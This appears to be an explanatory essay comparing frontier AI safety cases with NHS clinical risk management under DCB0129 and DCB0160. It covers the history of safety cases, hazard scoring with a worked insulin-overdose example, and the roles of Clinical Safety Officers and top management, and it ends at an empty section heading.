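# What frontier AI safety cases can learn from NHS clinical risk management of health software

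## Safety cases, the two NHS standards and frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, and someone else challenges it. Operators of British nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. In 2009 the National Health Service (NHS) in England applied the idea to ordinary health software. The maker of an electronic patient record system and the hospital that installs it must each explain in writing how the system could harm patients and why the remaining risk is tolerable. Developers of the most capable AI models have now begun to write safety cases or similar reports.

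Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed how six British industries use safety cases. In their account, the argument has to establish that the organisation has found the risks the system poses, put suitable controls in place, and has a way to check whether those controls keep working. Test results alone do not make a safety case. A hospital could have a thick file of passed tests for a prescribing system and still have no explanation of why those tests cover the ways a doctor might order the wrong dose. The argument provides that explanation, and a reader who disagrees can point to the step they dispute.

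### From nuclear plants to hospitals

Safety cases began in nuclear regulation. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal requirement for a safety case to 1965. Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety official in the Australian government, explains in *Safety Cases* that a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and that a standard condition of the licence requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

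Other industries followed, often after a disaster. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive. From 1984, British regulations required chemical manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore oil industry adopted the method only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Railways adopted it in 1994, during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence added it to its procurement standard in 1996.

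Wilkinson uses two pieces of factory law to show how this kind of regulation differs from a list of fixed rules. The Power Press Regulations 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check that with a yes or a no. The Factories Act 1961 required owners to fence every dangerous part of their machinery securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and what sort of fence would do. A safety case regime also sets a goal, but requires the operator to show in writing how it has met that goal. The operator analyses what could go wrong, chooses the controls and describes them. The regulator tests the reasoning and can forbid the activity if it finds serious gaps. In the regimes Wilkinson describes, an accepted safety case then becomes a set of fixed rules written by the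 operator, who commits an offence by running the plant in any other way.

The operator writes the safety case because it knows the installation better than any inspector, and because a detailed rulebook goes out of date when technology changes. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case. The operator of one 1970s oil platform noticed while writing its safety case that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. But Wilkinson adds the condition that someone competent and independent, with legal powers, has to read what the operator writes.

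Nobody really knows how well safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found that none of the industries they reviewed had adopted them because of empirical evidence. The industries adopted them because it seemed plainly better to state the reasoning about safety than to leave it unstated. An official evaluation of the British chemical regulations found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. Makers of civil aircraft do not have to produce safety cases for certification, yet civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate. Good evidence would be hard to get. On the railways, for example, the safety case regime arrived together with privatisation, so no one can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

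There is better evidence of how safety cases fail. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, written only a year or two earlier. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, recounts that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the document to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. About 40% of the risks in it lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that satisfy a requirement without changing how safe the system is. One cause he identified was that people wrote such documents to prove a conclusion they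 had already assumed. He endorsed advice from two safety engineers at the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". He also wanted the Ministry to rename the documents "Risk Cases". Even so, he called safety cases invaluable when properly used, and recommended that the Ministry keep them.

### Hazard, risk, control measure and residual risk

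All these regimes share a small vocabulary, which can be explained with the example of a pan of water boiling on the hob in a house with a toddler. The boiling water is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Harm requires an event, such as the child pulling the handle. The risk combines two judgements, how badly the child would be hurt and how likely that is. Control measures reduce one or the other. Moving the pan to the back ring, turning its handle to the wall or putting a gate across the kitchen door makes the accident less likely, while boiling less water would make the burn less severe. The risk that remains after these measures, because people forget to shut gates, for example, is the residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether to accept it or do more.

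Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers first try to remove a hazard, and reduce the risk only where removal is impossible or would defeat the purpose of the system. In British safety law, the usual test for when risk reduction can stop is that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

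The NHS standards cover only harm to patients, and "clinical risk" means the severity of that harm combined with its likelihood. Suppose a prescribing screen lists two drugs with similar names next to each other, and a doctor could pick the wrong one. The software company can change the display or make the doctor confirm the choice. The hospital can train its staff and have a pharmacist check each order. The NHS has two standards because neither organisation can do the other's part.

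### DCB0129 and DCB0160

The NHS came to safety cases through the National Programme for IT, a large and troubled project to computerise the health service. In 2004 the National Patient Safety Agency published a review which found that the programme had no formal risk assessment and no system for managing clinical safety. The people who set out to fix this borrowed from other industries and, according to Sujan and colleagues, drew most on the defence standard that already required safety cases.

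DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, the organisations that design, build or adapt health IT systems. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy those systems, such as hospital trusts and GP practices. DCB stands for Data Coordination Board, the body that published the standards. Both first appeared in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under either standard, an organisation keeps a hazard log, a maintained record of each hazard and its control measures, and writes a Clinical Safety Case Report, which presents the argument and the evidence. A Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician, approves both documents. A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every deploying organisation has to write its own because wards, staff and neighbouring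 systems differ from place to place. The two standards overlap with ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. Shahidipour's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026) explains that software covered by both regimes has to satisfy both, and that only the NHS standards require a Clinical Safety Officer and oblige the manufacturer to share its Clinical Safety Case Report with the deploying organisation.

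The standards are under review, partly because of AI, and the NHS is still working out what a safety case for an AI system should look like. NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of machine learning and of tools that listen to consultations. The manufacturers, care providers and safety officers who joined its 11 focus groups in 2025 all wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and every group named the governance of AI as a gap. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

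### Frontier models and their safety reports

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer chemistry questions, and its developer sells access without knowing most of the uses customers will find. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models in September 2023. It was the first company to do so. In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, counts 11 other companies that have followed.

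Some of these frameworks now call for safety cases by name. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its safety case as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks from a model's most dangerous capabilities to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body reviews the argument, and the model goes on general release only if that body approves. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess how far its systems pose catastrophic risk given their capabilities and the company's safeguards. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, welcome the interest in safety cases but argue that those for frontier AI so far differ greatly from established practice.

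### What the NHS can and cannot tell AI developers

Researchers who propose safety cases for frontier models tend to justify them by their record in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that this justification holds only if the techniques used in those industries are adopted along with the name. The NHS is a less flattering precedent than nuclear power, but in several ways a closer one. Its standards cover software, which changes every few weeks or months, and many organisations use a product made by one company. Healthcare also took the method from other industries and had little experience with it. Sujan and colleagues observed in 2016 that healthcare had no agreed notion of acceptable risk and less mature safety management than the industries it was copying. Much the same is true of AI companies today. The NHS also has no equivalent of a nuclear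 inspector. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues note in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that no central mechanism monitors whether organisations comply, and the person who approves a safety case usually works for the organisation that wrote it.

Unlike the AI industry, the NHS has also required safety cases for long enough that researchers can check how many get written. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the deployed digital tools for which they obtained data, 17.3% had the safety cases required by both standards, and 70.1% had neither. These figures measure documentation rather than safety, since a tool may be safe without a safety case or, like the Nimrod aircraft, unsafe with one. Seven years after the standards appeared, Sujan and colleagues could find no published information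 on whether NHS safety cases had reduced harm. The survey does show that most of the required safety cases had not been written, even though the requirement was more than a decade old.

Some of this may not carry over to frontier AI. A follow-up analysis that BMJ Group summarised in August 2026 found an average of about one full-time Clinical Safety Officer per NHS organisation, and many of those officers had other jobs. The few leading AI developers are rich enough that they could staff the work properly. But if nobody checked the work, that could do the same damage in an AI company as in a hospital.

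The two fields differ more deeply in their subject matter. Health software has a defined use, and the people it may hurt are an identifiable group, the patients of the organisation that deploys it. A Clinical Safety Officer can walk through a ward and ask what happens if a screen shows the wrong dose. A safety case is defined for a "given use in a given setting", and a general-purpose model has neither. Its harms may also fall on people who have never used it. Much of the work on frontier safety cases concerns catastrophes, which one influential proposal put at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Combining severity with likelihood is a serviceable guide to risk when the harm is a wrong prescription. But when the harm is the end of human control over events, the severity looks infinite, as Feakins and colleagues remark, and a negligible likelihood no longer shows that the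 risk is acceptable.

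## How a hazard is identified, scored and argued under the NHS standards

Both NHS standards require the same procedure for every hazard. An organisation defines what the system is for, lists the ways it could harm a patient, scores each one, reduces any risk that scores too high and records all this in the hazard log. For example, in *Developing a Safety Case for Electronic Prescribing*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2019) analysed a prescribing system at three teaching hospitals. They sorted its hazards into five categories, including wrong dose and wrong medication. They worked through the wrong medication category in detail and explained that the method applies equally well to the others.

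Suppose a doctor means to order 6 units of insulin, but the system produces an order for 60. The causes, controls and scores in this example are illustrative, but the rules and scales come from the NHS standards.

### Scope and intended use

Clause 4.2 of DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to define what its system does and what it is for. The manufacturer might specify, for example, that doctors use the system to order medicines for adult inpatients on general wards. All later steps depend on these limits. An ordinary adult dose could kill a small child, so a hazard analysis for adult wards cannot support conclusions about a children's ward.

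Jia and colleagues began with a step-by-step model of prescribing. They defined the steps as clinical acts, such as choosing the right medication, rather than mouse clicks, such as a right click for more options. They then linked each act to the software function behind it, so that doctors and engineers could use the same diagram to ask what might go wrong at each step.

White (2019) points out in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* that health IT affects patients only through what clinicians do with it. White was then a safety engineer at NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT. Before the order for 60 units reaches the patient, a nurse usually sees it, and often a pharmacist does too, and either may notice the mistake. These checks make the risk lower than the software alone would suggest, but also harder to estimate.

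### Finding the hazards

The manufacturer must then identify the "known and foreseeable hazards" to patients, in both normal and fault conditions (clause 4.3.1). In a fault condition, something has broken. For example, the system might lose a decimal point when it passes the order to the pharmacy's software. In normal conditions, the software works as its designers intended and can pass all its tests, but the patient can still get the wrong dose, perhaps because the doctor picked from a list that showed 6 and 60 next to each other.

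The standards leave the choice of method open. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* mentions several, including a structured "what if" exercise that goes through the product's functions one by one. Jia and colleagues held eight workshops with three consultants, two nurses, two pharmacists, two safety engineers, two researchers and two engineers from the supplier. They started from the "five rights" of medication safety (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time) and turned each into a category of error. A team can then apply five prompts from software engineering (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to each category. For the choice of medication, these prompts produced seven hazards, including a lost prescription, a duplicate and a harmful interaction. For doses, they would produce hazards such as an order with no dose, a default dose that nobody chose,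 or a correction that arrives after the nurse has given the injection.

White argues that a hazard description should cover the harm scenario, the point in the patient's care where it arises and the harm that could credibly follow. "Server failure" is a poor description by that test because it leaves out the patient. A clinician would know what to judge from "a nurse gives ten times the intended dose of insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low".

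Jia and colleagues then drew each hazard as a bow tie, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They found eight causes of a wrong medication, of which three lay in the technology, three in the people using it and two in the working environment. Sorting the causes this way helps because different people can act on different causes. A supplier can strike out options that do not apply to the patient, but only the hospital can stop interruptions on a ward at key times.

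### Severity, likelihood and the matrix

Next the team estimates how badly the hazard could hurt someone and how likely that harm is. NHS Digital used a scale with five classes for each. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), produced by NHS Digital and the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB) to support a national standard for children's health records, sets out the scale in full. The same scale appears in the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

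| Severity | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (not used) | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury, short-term recovery unlikely |
| Major | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury, short-term recovery unlikely | Severe injury, short-term recovery likely; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury, short-term recovery likely; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury, short-term recovery unlikely; significant psychological trauma |
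| Significant | Minor injury, short-term recovery unlikely; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury, short-term recovery likely; minor upset; inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury, short-term recovery likely; minor upset; inconvenience; anything negligible | (not used) |

Any harm moves up one class if it affects several patients. The scale ends at Catastrophic, so two deaths and two hundred deaths get the same rating.

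A matrix then combines severity with likelihood to give a score from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood of the harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: certain or almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High: not certain but very possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low: could occur, but in the great majority of cases will not | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
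| Very low: negligible or nearly negligible | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Jia and colleagues give a tenfold insulin overdose as an example of a fatal error, and the death of one patient counts as Major. That rating is open to doubt, because in their workshops they found it very hard to settle the severity of a hazard. The same mistake does different damage depending on the drug, the patient's condition and what is happening on the ward. They also found little in the literature linking types of medication error to degrees of harm.

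Likelihood is harder still, because the team has to estimate how likely the harm is rather than how often the system produces a wrong order. Habli, White and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?*, found that NHS teams sometimes confuse the two and so overestimate the risk. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England and 712 deaths from the avoidable harm they cause, or roughly one death for every 330,000 errors. A team that scored the likelihood of a wrong order might rate it High and get a risk score of 4, when the likelihood of death might be rated Low and give a 3.

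*Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a randomised trial in children's prescribing, measured harm from prescribing errors by having panels search patients' records. With paper prescribing, about 10 in every 1,000 errors led to harm, compared with about 9 in every 1,000 during the first 70 days of electronic prescribing. Dose errors played a part for 15 of the 21 children harmed. The rate of harm per 1,000 orders was 1.45 on paper and 1.55 on the computer, a difference well within the margin of error. These figures don't support assuming that prescribing becomes safer from the day a hospital switches over.

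Even with good data, a team would still have to judge whether one death in 330,000 errors is "low" or "negligible", because the likelihood classes have no numerical definitions. If the team chooses Medium likelihood for the insulin overdose, which has Major severity, the risk score is 3.

Not everyone uses this matrix. BSMHFT's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023), from a mental health trust in Birmingham and Solihull, explains that each standard's specification sets the requirements, while the accompanying guidance only suggests ways of meeting them. Many trusts use a different matrix that came from the National Patient Safety Agency. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from a trust in Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, has one of this type. Staff rate the consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and multiply that rating by a likelihood score. A supplier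 could therefore give a risk a score of 3 while a hospital gives the same risk a 10.

### Comparing the score with criteria set in advance

Before scoring any hazards, the organisation must write down in a clinical risk management plan which scores it will accept, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing an unwelcome score. On the NHS Digital scale, a risk scored 1 needs no action. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. A 3 is "undesirable" and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. If the score is 4 or 5, the organisation must remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

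If this comparison shows that the initial risk is already acceptable, the requirements on control measures do not apply (clause 5.1.2). RDaSH's own policy likewise calls for further controls only where staff judge the initial risk unacceptable. The exemption can cover most of a hazard log. In the *Clinical Safety Case Report* for a national standard on personalised care plans, 13 of the 17 hazards scored an acceptable 2 at the outset, and 14 did after further mitigation.

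Exempting trivial hazards from months of work is sensible, but the exemption depends on the initial score, and organisations disagree about what that score includes. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject, reports that entries under "existing controls" vary enormously between organisations. The standards define initial clinical risk as the risk after allowing for "any retained risk control measures", but do not define a retained measure.

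In the insulin example, the team might count the pharmacist's check of each order as an existing control. It could then rate the likelihood of a death as Very low from the start, score the hazard 2 and stop there. The team would not have to redesign the dose list. It also would not have to find out whether the pharmacist catches tenfold overdoses on a Sunday, because the duty to verify controls is one of the requirements that would no longer apply. Safehand counts common practice and professional training as existing controls and everything the project adds as additional ones. If every team did this, scores would be easier to compare, but a routine check by staff would still lower the initial score, so a team could still avoid verifying that check.

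### Control measures and whether they work

The insulin overdose scores 3, so it needs control measures. The team might begin with training and an on-screen warning. Warnings in prescribing software have typically covered drug interactions, allergies, duplicate orders and basic dose ranges, according to *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, and most are the same for all patients. A dose-range check of this kind could let the order for 60 units through, because some patients need that much. The team therefore lowers the likelihood only from Medium to Low. The score is still 3, because the matrix gives a hazard of Major severity a 3 at either likelihood.

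To reach a 2, the team has to make the death a nearly negligible possibility. It might remove the adjacent doses from the list and have the system block any order far above the patient's previous dose until a second prescriber confirms it. Clause 6.1.2 then requires the team to check whether these measures create new hazards or worsen old ones. The block could delay insulin for a patient who suddenly needs much more in an emergency, and that hazard needs its own entry and score. Warnings can also create a hazard. Jia and colleagues cite alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them, as a risk that electronic prescribing introduces.

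Clause 6.3.3 requires the manufacturer to verify that the controls work, not just that they are installed. A tester can quickly show that the system blocks an order for 60 units, but finding out whether doctors respond sensibly to the block, or get a colleague to confirm every order without looking, requires evidence of how they behave. Jia and colleagues would use records of errors, which hospitals can compile from patient charts, incident reports, interviews and direct observation. For example, they would judge "Tall Man" lettering, which capitalises the parts of similar drug names that differ, by how often prescribers still select the wrong drug. Most evidence of this kind becomes available only after the system is in use. They also found that data from before electronic prescribing is hard to obtain, so a hospital may be unable to show that its system is an improvement over paper prescribing.

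### Residual risk

The score after controls is the residual risk, which the organisation compares with the same criteria. In NHS Digital's safety case for the children's record standard, five of the seven hazards started above 2, and three of those remained at 3 after controls. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, so NHS Digital had to explain why it was. For missing data and mistaken identity, it gave the same explanation word for word, that nobody can reduce the severity and the likelihood is already as low as it can be. The third hazard was that organisations might not adopt the standard at all. The only realistic further measure was an Act of Parliament, which the team judged impractical.

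When a residual risk remains unacceptable and no further control is practicable, the organisation must ask whether the clinical benefits outweigh it. Habli and colleagues describe such cases as rare and give the example of changing over from an old system to a new one. The risk may be temporarily high because so many services and patients depend on both systems, but the benefits of the new one may justify it.

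If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, clause 6.2.2 provides only that the project SHOULD be re-appraised. In standards of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation that an organisation may depart from for good reason, while "must" marks an obligation. A manufacturer that has found an unacceptable risk, run out of ways to reduce it and concluded that the benefits are too small therefore has no express duty under that clause to stop, and may carry on after re-appraising the project. The remaining safeguard at this point is that the people who have to approve the safety case can still refuse.

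The hazard log records the whole sequence, with one row for each hazard. One safety case report on the NHS standards directory lists twelve columns for its log. A completed row for the insulin overdose might read as follows, with the columns listed from top to bottom.

| Column | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard number | 14 |
| Hazard name | Insulin overdose |
| Description | The system produces an order for ten times the dose the prescriber intended, and a nurse gives it |
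| Potential clinical impact | Dangerously low blood sugar; death of one patient |
| Possible causes | The list shows 6 and 60 units together; the prescriber types an extra zero; a colleague interrupts the prescriber |
| Existing controls | The nurse checks the dose before the injection |
| Unmodified risk rating | Major, Medium: 3 |
| Proposed mitigations | Separate the doses in the list; block orders far above the previous dose until a second prescriber confirms; train prescribers |
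| Modified risk rating | Major, Very low: 2 |
| Actions and notes | Test the block before release; count confirmations each month; see hazard 15, delayed insulin |
| Owner of the residual risk | Chief pharmacist |
| Status | Open until the tests pass |

### The argument behind the log

The standards do not state explicitly how the scores in a hazard log support the conclusion that a system is safe. Habli and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning and diagrammed it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of showing how claims in a safety argument depend on each other and on evidence.

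The top claim in the safety argument is that the health IT system is safe to use in the defined care setting. It is supported by a second claim, that the organisation has accepted and is managing the residual risk of every identified hazard in the hazard log. The organisation can accept a risk that meets the criteria in the matrix. It can also accept one that does not, if further control is impracticable and the clinical benefits outweigh the risk. The hazard log is the evidence in both cases. Jia and colleagues used the same structure for their three hospitals. They noted that a fuller version would replace the reference to the log with a separate argument for each hazard, including evidence that each control works.

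The argument that a system is safe because the organisation has accepted the risk of every hazard it identified assumes that it identified every hazard that matters. The diagram does not show this assumption. If nobody in the workshop thought of the insulin overdose, the scores would not change and the diagram would still look complete. The case would look just as strong, with one fewer risk to justify. Checking the scores more carefully would not reveal the omission.

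No team can prove that its list of hazards is complete, and the standards require only "known and foreseeable" hazards to be identified. A team can make omissions less likely by using systematic prompts, a mixed group of people and templates. NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety documentation* includes a generic hazard log for online and video consultations, which draws on similar systems but is described as for reference only and not definitive. In practice, a list is often treated as complete when those present agree that it is. For the children's record standard, five people met online for three hours in November 2018: the Clinical Safety Officer, a safety engineer, a GP, a paediatrician and a business analyst. They agreed that the seven hazards from an earlier assessment were "bounding", meaning that they covered the full range of hazards. But they were assessing only a set of record headings,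 not the software itself, and a prescribing system can go wrong in far more ways.

The argument also takes hazards one at a time. Forty hazards that each score 2 lead to the same conclusion as four.

### What the hospital has to add

According to White, deployment has its own standard because European medical device law covered putting a safe product on the market, but not what happened after a hospital installed it. International standards bodies drafted two specifications for health software, one for making it and one for deploying it. Neither won the 75% of votes it needed, but the NHS adopted both, and they became DCB0129 and DCB0160.

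Under DCB0160, the hospital follows the same steps and adds what the manufacturer cannot know about the operational environment and local customisation. For example, the manufacturer may have assumed that a pharmacist checks each insulin order, while the hospital has no ward pharmacist at weekends. Local customisation can also weaken a control that the manufacturer has tested, for instance if the hospital can set its own limit for the dose block or load its own list of medicines. The hospital may therefore score the same hazard differently from the manufacturer, and both scores may be right.

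The hospital usually starts from the supplier's work. NHS England tells GP practices to understand the manufacturer's risk assessment and then form their own. Some suppliers provide a template for the hospital's safety case. The *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* from Concentric, which makes software for recording patients' consent, already summarises 15 hazards, six rated moderate and nine low. The hospital adds a link to its own modified version of the company's hazard log. This saves a lot of work, and the supplier probably knows best how its product fails. But a hospital that changes little also inherits the supplier's omissions, and the supplier was least able to foresee local hazards.

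DCB0160 also covers decommissioning, the removal of a system from use. Switching off a prescribing system can be as dangerous as introducing one, because staff have to move every current order to the replacement. If an insulin order stays active in both systems, two nurses may each give the dose.

### Incidents and modifications

A safety case describes the system as it was when it was approved. Clause 7.2 of DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to collect and review safety incidents after deployment and to revisit the case in light of them. DCB0160 places a matching duty on the hospital. Suppose a nurse stops an order for 60 units that two prescribers had confirmed. No patient is harmed, but the team had rated the likelihood as Very low because it expected the second prescriber to catch the error. The team must now review both that rating and the control. NHS England advises practices to report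 such events to the manufacturer, to the organisation that commissions their care and through the national reporting service, because other sites may have the same problem.

Under clause 7.3, modifications also trigger the process. If the supplier redesigns the dose screen, it has to assess the change as it assessed the original, because a new layout could put 6 and 60 next to each other again. Reassessing each change was manageable when suppliers released software in large, occasional versions. NHS England acknowledges that many now develop and release it in small, continuous steps, and gives this as one reason for reviewing the standards. Its focus groups also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after deployment.

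As of 2019, Jia and colleagues were still planning to update the safety case with live data, such as how often prescribers override warnings, and to recalculate confidence in each part of the argument as the data changed. A rising override rate would then prompt the hospital to act before a patient received an overdose.

Under the current standards, revisiting the case after an incident depends on someone recognising the incident and reporting it. Habli and colleagues cite a review of 850 health IT events reported to NHS Digital between 2005 and 2011, of which 68% were hazardous and 3% involved harm to patients, including three deaths. The reviewers cautioned that staff under-report such events, so the figures do not measure how common they are. When a patient on insulin collapses, staff may attribute it to the illness, and unless someone traces it to the order, the score in the hazard log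 will stay at 2.

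## Who signs an NHS safety case and under what legal duty

When NHS staff say that someone has "signed off" a system, they may mean that a Clinical Safety Officer has approved the safety documents or that a senior manager has accepted the risk those documents describe. In the insulin example, the officer approves a hazard log in which the overdose has a residual score of 2. The chief executive then decides that the hospital will use the system even though, by the hospital's own analysis, it could kill a patient.

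### Approving the documents and accepting the risk

The Clinical Safety Officer must approve the clinical risk management plan (clause 3.2.2), every version of the hazard log (3.3.2) and every Clinical Safety Case Report (3.5.2). The officer judges whether the team looked for hazards properly and whether the evidence supports the scores. An officer could rightly approve a log that leaves the insulin overdose with a score of 3, because the log is accurate and complete. The hospital's managers could read the same log and decide not to deploy.

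In a deploying organisation, clause 2.2.2 of DCB0160 requires top management, the person or group with overall accountability for the system, to authorise the deployment and accept the residual risk. At RDaSH, the chief executive or the director of health informatics does this on behalf of the trust. The person who authorises deployment also provides the resources, assigns the staff and nominates the Clinical Safety Officer, who must approve the safety case.

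DCB0129 requires less of a manufacturer. Under clause 2.2.2, the company only has to define its levels of authorisation in the risk management plan, and the standard does not set how senior the person who releases a product must be. A plan could let a product manager release any version whose hazards all score 2 or below and send the rest to the board, or it could let the product manager release every version. Either plan would satisfy the clause. The lighter requirement makes some sense because the hospital is the one that exposes patients to the system, but a design flaw in a widely sold product reaches every hospital that buys it.

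Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 3* (2025) calls the duties of top management "surprisingly light". These duties cover resources, competent staff and authorisation, but nobody has to govern how the organisation carries out the safety process from month to month. The Clinical Safety Officer is responsible for making sure people follow the process. Safehand considers this a poor substitute for formal governance, because people take shortcuts when nobody senior is checking.

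Official descriptions of the Clinical Safety Officer's role can confuse the officer's approval with acceptance of the risk. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England wrote that officers "provide clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". A chief executive might reasonably conclude from this that the officer had already taken responsibility for the risk. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* says that, "contrary to what is often said", the officer is not personally accountable for clinical safety, and top management always is. DCB0160 supports this by making top management responsible for accepting residual risk. If managers treat the officer's approval as the decision, nobody has really considered whether the hospital should accept the risk.

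### The Clinical Safety Officer

NHS England says the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and enough training in clinical safety and risk management. The consultation describes the eligible group a little more broadly, as registered health or care professionals, including social workers.

The officer needs a clinical background to know what 60 units of insulin would do to a patient and how a busy ward would respond. Professional registration also gives the officer a duty independent of the employer. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which regulates nurses and midwives, both expect registrants to speak up when patients are at risk. If a registrant's conduct falls seriously short, a tribunal or panel can restrict how they work, suspend them or strike them off. These duties extend to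 work away from the bedside, so a doctor who knowingly approved a false safety case could lose the right to practise medicine.

That deters dishonesty. It probably does less to deter an officer from approving a thin hazard log in good faith, because a regulator usually has to hear of a problem before it can act, and few people outside the organisation will see the log. A chief executive with no clinical registration has no equivalent regulator. The government was still working out how to regulate NHS managers when it published its consultation response, *Leading the NHS* (2025). The person who approves the documents may therefore have more to lose professionally than the person who accepts the risk.

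The officer's professional duty can conflict with their employment, since they usually work for the organisation whose safety case they approve. At RDaSH the officers are the head of information quality and the information quality manager. If either refused to approve a report, they would hold up a deployment that the chief executive or the director of health informatics has to authorise. NHS England's *Clinical safety*, a guidance page for software developers, says that a software company can hire an officer from outside, but the company still pays that officer.

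An insider who works with the engineers can object to a dose list while it is still a sketch, when moving the 6 away from the 60 takes almost no work, whereas an outside assessor would typically arrive after the software was finished. An insider also hears about workarounds that staff would not mention to an inspector. But Wilkinson's condition for a safety case regime was a competent, independent reader with legal powers. The standards try to secure competence, but they rely on the officer's character and professional conscience for independence, and they give the officer only the power to withhold approval.

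Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups worried that officers' skills and support vary between organisations. The consultation that followed covered whether the standards should keep the role, whether it needs a clearer definition, and what officers most need, such as protected time or backing from senior leaders. None of its 41 questions is directly about officers' independence from their employers.

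NHS England also asked whether experienced people without a clinical registration should be able to become officers, perhaps with extra training or under a registered professional's supervision. At present, a nurse with suitable training can approve an NHS hazard log, but a safety engineer with twenty years' experience on the railways cannot. Opening the role would bring in people who are better at analysing risk, but they would not answer to a professional regulator unless the new route included some other form of registration.

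### The handover from manufacturer to hospital

DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to give its Clinical Safety Case Report to the organisation that receives the system. When a hospital buys the system, DCB0160 requires it to check that the manufacturer has complied with DCB0129, and then to write its own safety case.

The most important part of the handover is the list of controls that the manufacturer expects someone else to operate. Shahidipour explains that the manufacturer must tell the deploying organisation about any controls it has transferred, and that the organisation must assess them and put them in place. If the manufacturer scored the insulin overdose at 2 because a second prescriber has to confirm any unusually high dose, a hospital with one doctor on the ward at night has to find another way to get that confirmation or score the hazard higher. Without the manufacturer's report,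 the hospital might never learn that the low score depended on a second prescriber.

Small organisations struggle to meet their half of the duty. A GP practice may have nobody qualified to be a Clinical Safety Officer, so NHS England suggests that it ask its commissioning organisation or its network of neighbouring practices for advice. The integrated care board, which plans and pays for local NHS services, may do some of the work. National teams have also assessed some systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, they assessed software that sorts patients' requests before they get an appointment. In every case, the practice remains responsible for running the system safely.

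Neither standard requires an outside body to approve either safety case. For certain national purchasing contracts, however, NHS England's clinical safety group reviews the supplier's plan, hazard log and report and issues a "Clinical Authority to Release". The supplier requirements in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* include a version-controlled hazard log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, and documents good enough for hospitals to make their own informed assessment. The check is lighter for a company that only wants to connect its software to NHS services. The company declares that it complies with DCB0129, and NHS England reserves the right to appraise the declaration.

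### The duty to "have regard"

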